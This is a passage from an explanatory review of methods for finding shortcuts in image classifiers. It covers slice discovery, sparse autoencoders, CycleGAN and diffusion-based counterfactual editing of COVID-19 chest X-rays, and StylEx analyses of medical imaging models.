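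Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in slice j. The exponent γ sets the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the embedding, and Eyuboglu's team used γ = 10. An image's label contributes a factor of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if 90% of the slice has that label, but only about 0.001 if half of it does. So the model tends to form slices in which nearly all images share a label and a prediction, such as a slice of false positives. Domino fits 25 slices and returns those in which labels and predictions differ most.

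Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. CLIP gives texts and images comparable embeddings, so Domino takes the average embedding of the slice, subtracts the average embedding of its most common class, and finds the phrase, among thousands, whose embedding best matches the result.

The team tested Domino on 1,235 cases they built: 984 with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. Each case had a classifier and a known slice on which it was at least 10 percentage points less accurate. The team created these weaknesses by making a subclass rare in the training data, correlating the label with another property, or mislabelling part of a subclass. Domino recovered 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, Domino's top phrase was the right name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on the type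 of weakness. The recovery rate may slightly understate Domino's success, because a classifier can have other weak slices that nobody labelled.

The slices made by correlation are the most relevant to shortcuts, and a much simpler method did better on these slices in photographs. It sorts images by label and prediction, so all false positives form one group. The result makes sense if the correlation is strong. If a smile detector depends on a copyright tag, most of its false positives will be unsmiling people with a tag, so clustering isn't needed to group them.

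Eyuboglu's team checked how many of the ten top-ranked images in each discovered slice belonged to the known slice. Across all the photograph cases with trained classifiers, the share was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP embeddings than with embeddings from the classifier under test. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a classifier that depends on a property also represents it. CLIP embeddings have a drawback for studying the classifier's signals, because the clusters show what CLIP separates and the classifier affects them only through its predictions.

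### What people conclude from groups of errors

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such slices lead people to correct conclusions in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to detect everyday objects in photographs and studied five of them: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They collected slices from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and from a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 images and described where they thought the network did badly.

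The researchers found enough new matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on its matching photographs than on photographs of the object in general.

| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
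| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. That advantage may be slightly inflated, because Domino was designed to group photographs by CLIP embeddings, and Johnson and colleagues also used CLIP to find candidate photographs for the check before confirming them by hand.

Descriptions that fitted the slice better were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The researchers suggest that this is because the algorithms select errors. Suppose a network detects 160 of 200 giraffes that stand behind trees, and an algorithm groups the 40 that the network misses. A person who sees 20 of those misses will conclude that trees are a serious problem, although the network detects 80% of the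 giraffes behind trees.

The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. They agreed on a slice of "broccoli on pizza", for example. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions.

Even a correct description does not show which signal causes the errors. A network might miss broccoli on pizza because of the cheese, the size of the broccoli pieces or the round shape behind them.

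Later methods mostly make the descriptions more explicit and easier to check. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers object detection and segmentation, statistically tests stated hypotheses instead of dividing up embedding space. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) adds written reports and patient data to medical images. It attributes errors to a property only if, among images of the same class, the error rate is much higher with the property than without it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains groups of errors through concepts and compares its explanations with Domino's. Comparing error rates still means comparing different images, so it has the same weakness as comparing horse photographs with and without hurdles.

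### Liver tissue

In *Quantification-based explainable artificial intelligence for deep learning decisions*, Takagi, Takeyama and colleagues (2025) described clusters with measurements to try to rely less on what people happen to notice. They studied a classifier that separates liver cancer from non-cancerous tissue in microscope images. Their data were 2,171 images from Keio University in Japan, each showing about one square millimetre of tissue, with 1,104 from surgery and 1,067 from needle biopsies.

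The classifier, a convolutional network called EfficientNetB3, processes patches of 256 by 256 pixels, up to 64 per image. The average of the patch scores determines how the whole image is classified. The clusters also consist of patches.

Takagi's team took the embedding of each validation patch from the end of the network and split the patches into two groups with k-means, then kept splitting each group in two to build a binary tree. A branch stopped dividing when it had fewer than 10 patches, or when the classifier gave more than 95% of its patches the same answer. In the second case, a larger branch also had to be recognisable from 14 measurements before it stopped dividing. Twelve of these describe the area, perimeter, roundness and darkness of the cell nuclei, and the other two are the number of nuclei and the share of the tissue that they fill.

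Many clusters contained blurred patches or patches without liver cells, which the classifier labelled more or less at random. The team removed the clusters with the highest error rates, one at a time, until accuracy on whole images began to fall. They repeated the procedure on five splits of the data. Accuracy was 97.8% with all patches and 97.5% with only the patches in the remaining clusters.

In a separate analysis with one division of the data, 50 clusters of cancer patches remained. For each cluster, the team noted which measurements distinguished it from other clusters and how it compared with non-cancerous tissue:

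- 26 clusters had more nuclei, and 1 had fewer
- in 16 clusters the nuclei filled more of the tissue, and in 2 they filled less
- 14 clusters had larger nuclei overall, and 2 had smaller ones
- 13 clusters had less round nuclei overall, and 1 had rounder ones

In the remaining clusters, the measurement either did not matter for telling the cluster apart or did not differ clearly. The six largest cancer clusters all had many nuclei that filled much of the tissue. The non-cancerous clusters varied more, with more nuclei in 12 and fewer in 13.

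These signals are plausible, and a pathologist found the explanations clinically relevant. However, the team had taken the measurements from established rules for diagnosing liver cancer, so the method could hardly have produced an answer that looked medically irrelevant. It could not have identified a scanner artefact or a fold in the tissue as a signal. Takagi and colleagues note that they also left out fatty changes and the arrangement of nuclei.

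The retained accuracy shows that the remaining patches are enough to classify the images, but not what the classifier uses within those patches. No experiment tested whether enlarging the nuclei or adding more of them raises the cancer score.

The results also varied with how the data was divided. Between 89 and 155 clusters remained, containing 48% to 83% of the patches. The team attributes this variation to the small dataset and expects more images to make the clusters more stable.

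A classifier trained only on biopsies called nearly all surgical tissue cancerous and was right 55.4% of the time. A classifier trained on both types was 93.2% accurate on surgical tissue and 95.3% accurate on biopsies. To see whether this classifier had learned features common to both types, the team counted how many of its 103 remaining clusters contained both. Only 22 had at least 10% of each type, and only 2 had at least 30%, so the embedding largely separated biopsies from surgical tissue.

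The team concluded that the classifier captures common features, but the counts suggest that most clusters each contain mainly one type of specimen, either biopsies or surgical tissue. About half of the images of each type show cancer, so the type barely helps predict the label, but the embedding still separates the two types strongly. The clusters would look the same whether the final layer ignores this difference or uses it to apply different standards to each type.

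### Sparse autoencoders and other dictionaries

K-means puts each patch in exactly one cluster, even if the patch shows both large nuclei and dark staining. Dictionary methods describe an embedding as a sum of several directions, each of which may correspond to a signal. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that both approaches solve the same problem under different constraints. They approximate the table of embeddings A, which has one row per image, by a product:

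A ≈ UVᵀ

The columns of V are the directions, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one image. In k-means, each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows any combination of amounts as long as none is negative. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative amounts but requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder calculates the amounts with a small neural network and keeps most of them at or near zero.

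Fel and colleagues compared the first three methods on ten ImageNet classes. For the ResNet-50 network, k-means reproduced the embeddings least accurately, with a relative error of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for PCA. But it was the most stable when they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the images, with an instability of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA. They also grouped images by how much each direction contributes to the class score, which brings the score into the clustering, as SpRAy does with heatmaps. For espresso, the groups included foam, latte art and the handle of the cup.

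Sparse autoencoders became popular for studying language models, and researchers have since applied them to images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained them on several kinds of vision model and obtained interpretable features. Here a feature is one of the autoencoder's directions, and its activation is how much of that direction an embedding contains.

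Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, went on to test whether such features affect a classifier's output. The classifier distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last grid of positions gives 49 embeddings per picture, each with 768 numbers. The autoencoder turned each embedding x into 8,192 activations z, most of them near zero, and then reconstructed the embedding as x̂. Training minimised

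mean squared error(x, x̂) + 0.01 × mean(|z|)

where the second term penalises large activations. The reconstruction preserved 99.8% of the variance in the test embeddings. Several features matched recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were mixed. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to the area around the engine, and only on the Boeing 737.

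For eight features, Sharma took the 50 patches with the strongest activation and blurred each one in its picture. This often lowered the score of the correct class more than blurring a random patch did. Sharma then set only the feature's activation to zero inside the network, using random features for comparison. The effects were much smaller than those of blurring, and the predicted aircraft never changed. Blurring a patch with landing gear also removes part of the fuselage and perhaps an engine. The classifier's evidence also seems to be spread over many features. So even when it seems clear what a feature responds to, and blurring its patches lowers the score, the classifier may depend on that feature much less than these results suggest.

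Other recent methods trace how features at different layers of a transformer affect one another. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes with previously reported shortcuts and found the expected features, including graffiti for "freight car". Intervening on these features reduced the network's dependence on the shortcuts with little loss of accuracy. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by looking for concepts that a network relies on for a class but that rarely occur with it in unbiased data. It found such concepts for "freight car" and "hummingbird" without anyone inspecting the features first.

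## COVID-19 chest X-rays: translating images between classes

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks and found strong evidence that they relied on incidental features of how people had collected the images. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The researchers used a GAN to translate whole X-rays from one class to the other, and they also changed single details by hand.

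### Two classes from two sources

DeGrave's team built their first dataset the way earlier teams had. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020) describes how its compilers gathered the collection by hand from publication figures and websites. The main text of DeGrave's preprint treats all 408 as positive, but a supplementary table lists only 312 positives.

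All the positive images therefore came from one source and nearly all the negative ones from another. Anything that distinguishes the sources, such as an arrow a journal author drew on a figure, predicts the label almost perfectly. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in an article from the university's computer science school, the Allen School (2021). Training a network to ignore the source would not fix the problem, because the network would have to ignore the label too.

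The second dataset was meant to be cleaner. It had 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same region. The team trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
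| US hospital and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network's AUROC advantage over guessing (0.5) shrank by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26. (The Allen School wrote that accuracy halved, but these figures are AUROC, not accuracy.) The Spanish networks lost even more, although their positive and negative images came from the same region.

The team checked three other explanations for the drop. Two simpler models, which might be less prone to learning accidental correlations, had the same problem. Training the networks on COVID-19 alone, without the 14 other findings they also predicted, did not help. Finally, the label might mean different things in the two datasets. Published X-rays probably show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. When the team counted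 Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the performance of networks trained on them still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

More recent work also attributes the problem more to the data than to the network design. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four chest X-ray datasets in which no design was consistently robust to a change of dataset.

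### Translation there and back

A drop in performance suggests that a network uses shortcuts but doesn't identify them. DeGrave's team looked for possible shortcuts with saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted image corners, the diaphragm, arrows and laterality markers (letters marking the patient's left or right side). They then used CycleGAN. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for tasks such as turning horses in photographs into zebras.

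CycleGAN needs two sets of images but no matching pairs, which suits medicine, where few patients have comparable X-rays with and without a disease. It trains two generators at once. G turns a negative X-ray x into a positive one, and F turns a positive X-ray y into a negative one. Each has its own discriminator. For G, the discriminator D tries to make this quantity as large as possible, while G tries to make it small:

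E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

Here E is an average over images, and D outputs the probability that an image is real. If D gives real positives 0.9 and translated images 0.1, the sum is −0.21. If G improves until D can do no better than output 0.5 for every image, the sum falls to −1.39.

This objective alone would allow G to replace a patient's X-ray with a realistic X-ray of somebody else. CycleGAN therefore also requires *cycle consistency*, which means that translating an image there and back should return the original. Training penalises the difference, pixel by pixel:

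E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

If G discarded the patient's anatomy, F could not restore it, so the ribs and heart tend to stay in place. DeGrave's team trained one CycleGAN on each dataset, and each took about a week to train on a single graphics processor.

When translating X-rays, the GAN made both lungs more opaque to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, which matches what radiologists look for. It also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

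CycleGAN was trained without the classifier, whereas other methods train the generator together with the classifier. CycleGAN learns how two sets of images differ, so its edits would have been the same if the classifier had used only the lungs. The edits can therefore show only whether a signal differs between the classes in the data, which is the first of the three questions about a signal. The preprint's heading for this part is "Data interpretability".

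An experiment on brain scans shows how closely the edits follow the make-up of the two sets. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained CycleGANs to convert one type of MRI scan into another. Half the scans of the first type showed tumours, and they varied the share with tumours in the second type from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, a separate classifier found tumours more often in the translated scans. When the second set contained only healthy scans, the GAN learned to erase tumours, although its task was only to change the scan type.

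### Testing the classifiers on translated X-rays

DeGrave's team then gave the translated X-rays to the classifiers. Against the original labels, the classifiers' AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 on the first dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 on the Spanish one. An AUROC of 0.14 means an originally negative X-ray scored higher than an originally positive one in 86% of pairs, so the classifiers mostly assigned the images to their new class.

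This result does involve the classifiers. Together, the GAN's changes outweighed whatever it left alone in their effect on the score. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave went further and said that the classifiers looked at the things the GAN changed. That doesn't follow for each change separately, because the GAN altered lungs, markers and borders in the same image, and any one of these changes could have reversed the score. In the earlier example with signals a and b, an edit that flips both also reverses the score, although the classifier doesn't use b.

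The score may even respond to something invisible. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. In one example, the pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, although the roof was plain grey on the map. The GAN had encoded the details in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Noise of about 1% of the brightness range disrupted the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression.

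Arrows on X-rays could have the same effect. Training penalises F for leaving an arrow in a supposedly negative X-ray, but also penalises both generators if the arrow does not return when the image is translated back. A faint trace of the arrow's position would avoid both penalties, and the classifier could react to that trace. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes more generally that it can be hard to tell whether such an image reflects the classifier, the generator's biases or artefacts.

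### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

DeGrave's team tested single signals by editing X-rays by hand. They swapped the patches containing the laterality markers between one positive and one negative X-ray and recorded the change in each logit. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

They tested shoulder position in a similar way. Shoulders tended to touch the upper border in positive X-rays and sit slightly lower in negative ones. They copied the shoulder region of a negative X-ray into its top corners and compared the effect with that of copying 1,000 random patches there. They repeated this on a second X-ray.

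| Edit | Logit before | Logit after | Probability after | Random patches with a larger effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative marker on a positive X-ray | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0.99 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Positive marker on a negative X-ray | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up, first X-ray | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up, second X-ray | −8.75 | −3.33 | 0.03 | 6 of 1,000 |

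These edits test the second question, whether the score changes when only the signal changes. The marker edit isolates its signal better because it leaves the rest of the X-ray intact. Moving the shoulders also covers whatever was in the corners and creates new edges, although the random patches do that too. The random patches are a weaker control for the markers, since most contain no letters or sharp contrasts. Swapping in a different marker from the same source would show whether the classifier responds to the marker's style or to any bright letter.

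The 1,000 comparisons are between patches, not patients, so these are local findings about four X-rays. None of the edits moved the probability clearly across 0.50. Swapping markers that the saliency maps had not highlighted changed the logits by less than 0.1, and many random patches had larger effects. Averaging the effect over all the X-rays with markers would show how much the classifier uses markers in general.

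### Removing the disease and keeping the hospital

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured the combined effect of such shortcuts across a whole test set. They recreated the confounded set-up with positive X-rays from the Spanish collection and negative ones from a US collection. They then removed the visible signs of COVID-19 from the positive X-rays but left the signs of their origin.

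Their editor is a diffusion model with two masks. One mask marks the area to change, here the boxes radiologists had drawn around signs of COVID-19. Inside the boxes, the text prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process" steers the denoising towards a normal X-ray. The other mask marks the area to keep, here everything outside the boxes. The editor restores this area after every denoising step, so laterality markers outside the boxes remain.

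The confounded classifier was 99.1% accurate on real test images. On 2,774 edited X-rays that it should have classified as negative, it was only 5.5% accurate, classifying nearly all of them as positive. A second classifier, trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish source, was 76.0% accurate on the edited images and 74.4% accurate on the real ones, which suggests that the first result was not caused by traces of disease left behind by poor editing. The evidence that remained after editing was therefore enough for the confounded classifier to label the images positive, though the test does not separate the effect of markers from that of positioning or contrast.

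The masks were important because when Pérez-García's team removed COVID-19 with an editor that had only a text prompt, the laterality markers changed and the contrast fell. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used text prompts to add diseases to normal X-rays. Adding one disease raised four classifiers' scores for others, which they took as a sign of shortcuts. However, radiologists found that these edits also made unintended changes, enlarging the heart in 92% of images with added fluid in the lungs and 35% to 50% of those with other diseases. Some of the higher scores for an enlarged heart may therefore have been correct.

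### Shortcuts that work in a new hospital

A classifier that passes a test at another hospital may still be using shortcuts. DeGrave's team trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the projection, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front. The networks did both well on a dataset they had not been trained on, with AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher. If men make up more of the positive cases in both places, a COVID-19 classifier can score better in both by recognising men, and the external test will not reveal this shortcut.

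Whether this happened depends on how each property relates to the disease in the two datasets. The preprint's supplement gives the make-up of the four sources:

| Source | Women | Front-to-back projection | Average age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US hospital (negative) | 43.5% | 40.0% | 46.9 |
| Publications and websites (mostly positive) | 35.8% | 26.0% | 57.0 |
| Valencia hospital (negative) | 50.9% | 4.7% | 65.5 |
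| Valencia region (positive) | 43.2% | 58.1% | 61.2 |

Men are more common in the positive source in both datasets, so sex could help a classifier in both. But the difference is small, and a classifier that used only sex would have an AUROC of about 0.54. Projection is associated with opposite labels in the two datasets, so a classifier that learned from the first that front-to-back images are usually negative would have an AUROC of about 0.23 on the Spanish one, far worse than guessing. The external test would therefore catch this shortcut. Shoulder position is a better candidate for a shortcut that the test would miss, since the team found the same difference between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets.

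DeGrave's team concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it was lost on new data and shortcuts could explain part of what remained. This is plausible, but the drop in AUROC does not measure how much of the performance came from real signs. A shortcut whose association with COVID-19 is reversed in a new hospital, as it is for projection here, can lower the score of a classifier that also detects the disease. Such a classifier may have learned more about COVID-19 than its performance on new data suggests.

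Saliency maps are not a reliable warning in such cases. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network of the same design as DeGrave's on the NIH X-rays to detect other chest conditions, and tested it on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. They checked whether the heatmap was concentrated on the chest more often when a positive finding was correct than when it was wrong. The AUROC for separating correct from wrong findings this way was 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three, with 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

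## Pets, eyes and chest X-rays: editing one attribute at a time with StylEx

CycleGAN changed the lungs, markers and borders of an X-ray all at once, and it was trained without the classifier. StylEx, which Google researchers introduced in *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021), trains a generator using the classifier under study. It then changes one of the generator's controls at a time and records how much each change moves the classifier's score. The paper applies StylEx to classifiers of pets, faces, birds, leaves and retinal photographs. Some earlier generators, such as Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, also used the classifier's output, but they changed all the relevant properties together.

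### Training the generator with the classifier

StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes realistic pictures of faces and other objects. An encoder E, a generator G and a discriminator learn together, while the classifier C stays fixed. The encoder turns an image x into a code, and the generator makes a new image from that code and the classifier's output for x:

x′ = G(E(x), C(x))

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

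Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the usual adversarial loss of a GAN.
- L_reg, a standard part of StyleGAN2, encourages steps of equal size in the code to change the image by similar amounts.
- L_rec, the reconstruction loss, is ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁. It compares the new image with the original pixel by pixel, then through the embeddings of a separate network (LPIPS), and finally through their codes.
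- L_cls, the classifier loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for the two images, Σₖ Cₖ(x′) log[Cₖ(x′) / Cₖ(x)], where k runs over the classes.

The last loss is 0 if the classifier gives both images the same probabilities. If it gives the original a 0.9 probability of being a cat and the reconstruction only 0.6, with the rest going to dog, the loss is 0.31. The generator therefore has to reproduce details that affect the classifier's output, even if they cover few pixels. A StyleGAN2 trained on retinal photographs without this loss, and without the classifier's output as an input, produced only images that the classifier labeled healthy, so editing them could not have shown which features the classifier uses to detect disease.

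### Searching StyleSpace

Before StyleGAN2 makes an image, it converts the code into a long list of numbers, each of which adjusts one channel inside the generator. The space of these lists is called *StyleSpace*. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found in 2020 that changing a single StyleSpace coordinate often alters a single visible property. Chen's team edited the same kind of coordinates in their eyeglasses tests, but their generator was trained without the classifier. In StylEx, the classifier's output is part of the code, so it directly affects the coordinates.

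A coordinate and the visible change that it makes are together called an attribute. To find the attributes that push images towards a class y, such as "dog", a search called AttFind starts with images that the classifier assigns to another class:

1. Shift each coordinate up and down in each image, and record the change in the logit for y.
2. Average the changes over all the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
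3. Discard any coordinate that raises the average logit in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
5. Remove the images in which this change raised the logit by more than a threshold, and repeat with the rest.

Step 5 favours coordinates that work on different images. Suppose there are ten cat pictures. Opening the mouth raises the dog logit by 3 in six of them, lengthening the muzzle raises it by 2 in the same six, and lowering the ears raises it by 2 in the other four. Averaged over all ten pictures, the effects are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8. AttFind selects the mouth first and removes the six pictures affected by it. Only the ears affect the remaining four, so AttFind selects them second, even though the muzzle has a larger average effect.

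These findings are global, but StylEx can also explain the classifier's answer for a single image. It tries the attributes on that image and shows those with the largest effects. For one person in the age tests, the five most influential attributes differed from those with the largest average effects. If changing any one attribute doesn't change the classifier's answer, StylEx combines attributes, adding one at a time until the answer changes. In a picture of a diseased leaf, three changes had small effects individually but changed the answer to "healthy" when combined.

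### Cats, dogs and faces

Lang's team tested StylEx on classifiers that were at least 95% accurate. For cats and dogs, the top attributes included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears. For perceived age, the top attribute was eyeglasses.

Two user studies tested whether people could recognise the attributes. In one, participants watched two animations of the same attribute and then picked which of two others also showed it. They were right 93% of the time for cats and dogs, 96% for perceived gender and 98% for perceived age. Guessing would give 50%. When Wu's method chose the coordinates from a standard StyleGAN2, participants were right 65%, 78% and 85% of the time. In the other study, participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one StylEx attribute, every description shared a word, and everyone wrote "glasses"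 for the top age attribute.

The team also tested 1,000 random images per classifier to measure how often changing up to ten attributes could reverse the classifier's prediction. Wu's method selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the labelled classes, without using the classifier's score.

| Classifier | Wu's coordinates, standard GAN | AttFind, standard GAN | AttFind, GAN trained with the classifier |
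| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Age of a face | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy and diseased leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Gender of a face | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The first two columns of results both come from a standard GAN, so the gap between them comes from how the coordinates were chosen. On faces, changing the coordinates that differ most between the classes reversed few of the classifier's answers, while changing those chosen by their effect on its score reversed most. This is good evidence that a signal's presence in the data is a poor guide to whether a classifier uses it. It also shows that reversing an answer depends on which ten coordinates are changed.

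Training with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for the retina, where the signs of disease are small. Cats and dogs were the hardest case, because changing ten attributes reversed only a quarter of the classifier's answers, and it took 40 to reverse 94%. *Explaining in Style* attributes this to the large visual differences between the two animals. The classifier seems to rely on many properties, so a short list of ears, eyes and mouth leaves out much of what it uses.

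### Eight medical tasks

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) used StylEx to study classifiers of photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. Doctors can perform some of the classifiers' tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but have no training in others, such as telling from a retina whether a person smokes.

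| Images | Task | AUROC | Attributes that passed the filter | Discussed in detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Outside of the eye | High blood sugar (HbA1c of 9% or more) | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Outside of the eye | Low haemoglobin (under 11 g/dL) | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
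| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black or other race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

The team aimed to study only classifiers with an AUROC above roughly 0.8, to make sure each had learned something relevant to its task. Four of the eight fall below that, and the ones for blood sugar and smoking reach only about 0.70. The attributes found for these four can still show what the classifier responds to, but they are weaker clues about the medical condition.

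The supplement to Lang and colleagues' 2023 preprint describes the search, which differs from AttFind. The generators had 5,952 StyleSpace coordinates. The team dropped the first 2,048 because they tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They shifted each of the others up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, half from each class, and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. A coordinate passed if this happened in more than about 10% of the images in each class, or more than about 20% in one class, and if the output changed in a consistent direction. The team adjusted these percentages by hand for each classifier to leave about ten attributes.

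The size of the shift and the threshold both affect what the search finds. If a coordinate's values follow a bell curve, shifting it four standard deviations from the average gives a value that only about 1 image in 30,000 exceeds. An attribute the search finds may therefore move the score only at extremes that rarely occur in patients. The 0.15 threshold is a change in probability, which is harder to reach for images that start near 0 or 1. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.65 takes a logit change of 0.6, but moving it from 0.02 to 0.17 takes 2.3.

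The filter left 42 attributes. There wasn't time to discuss them all, so one expert for each type of image chose which ones the panel would discuss. The panel had seven or eight members, including a radiologist or two ophthalmologists, machine-learning engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in how people use computers. They watched five animated examples of each attribute. The clinicians described the change first, and then the social scientists commented. They all searched the literature before meeting to agree on an interpretation.

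### Known signs and confounders

Several attributes matched signs doctors already know. The cataract score rose when spokes grew from the edge of the lens towards its centre, and when the red reflection from the retina dimmed. Wider retinal veins raised the smoking score, and narrower retinal arteries raised the score for high blood pressure. Fainter vessels on the white of the eye raised the score for low haemoglobin. On chest X-rays, an enlarged left side of the heart and a wider space between the lungs raised the score for abnormality.

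These results help confirm that the method can find real signs, but they don't show how often it does. The expert who chose the 15 attributes for discussion favoured clear changes that looked physiologically plausible. This made known signs more likely to reach the panel, and unexplained or implausible ones less likely.

Other attributes probably reflect who was in the dataset. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the score for low haemoglobin. The classifier also predicted sex, and the eyeliner attribute was associated with a higher female score. Women of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin, so the panel suspected that eyeliner was standing in for sex. Photographing the same people with and without eyeliner would test whether the classifier uses it, since their haemoglobin would not change.

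For chest X-rays, exposure affected the abnormality score, but the published paper contradicts itself about the direction, as the preprint did. The abstract and discussion attribute the effect to underexposure, while the results section describes over-exposed, darker images. More exposure makes an X-ray darker, so the results section is internally consistent, and it also agrees with the preprint's detailed table of attributes. Darker X-rays therefore probably scored as more abnormal. The panel attributed the effect to portable machines, which hospitals often use to X-ray very sick patients in bed and whose exposure varies more. In those images, the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back, the same projection that differed between the COVID-19 datasets.

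The panel's first guess about a confounder could be wrong. In the race classifier, higher collarbones lowered the score for Black race. Collarbones tend to appear higher in bedside X-rays, which are taken front-to-back, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these because they are in hospital more often. That would have produced the opposite effect. But in this dataset, 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays were front-to-back, compared with 75.9% of White patients', which fits the direction StylEx found. A classifier that used only this small difference in projection would have an AUROC of about 0.54, so most of the race classifier's 0.961 must come from something else.

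More visible bones also raised the score for Black race. Some studies have found that average bone density differs between racial groups, but the panel declined to conclude that the cause was biological, because nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors could also contribute.

One attribute that might be a new medical sign was a paler eyelid margin, which raised the score for high blood sugar. The panel suggested disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, which is more common in people with diabetes. However, everyone in this dataset had diabetes. The explanation therefore works only if the gland disease also varies with blood sugar among people who already have diabetes, and the panel named makeup, medicines and irritants as alternatives. (The retinal attribute for sex was also unexpected, since its direction contradicted earlier research.)

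A thicker pale ring around the cornea, which is common in older people, lowered the score for high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain may be unusually healthy. The researchers checked how blood sugar and eye disease varied with age in the dataset, and the results supported this explanation.

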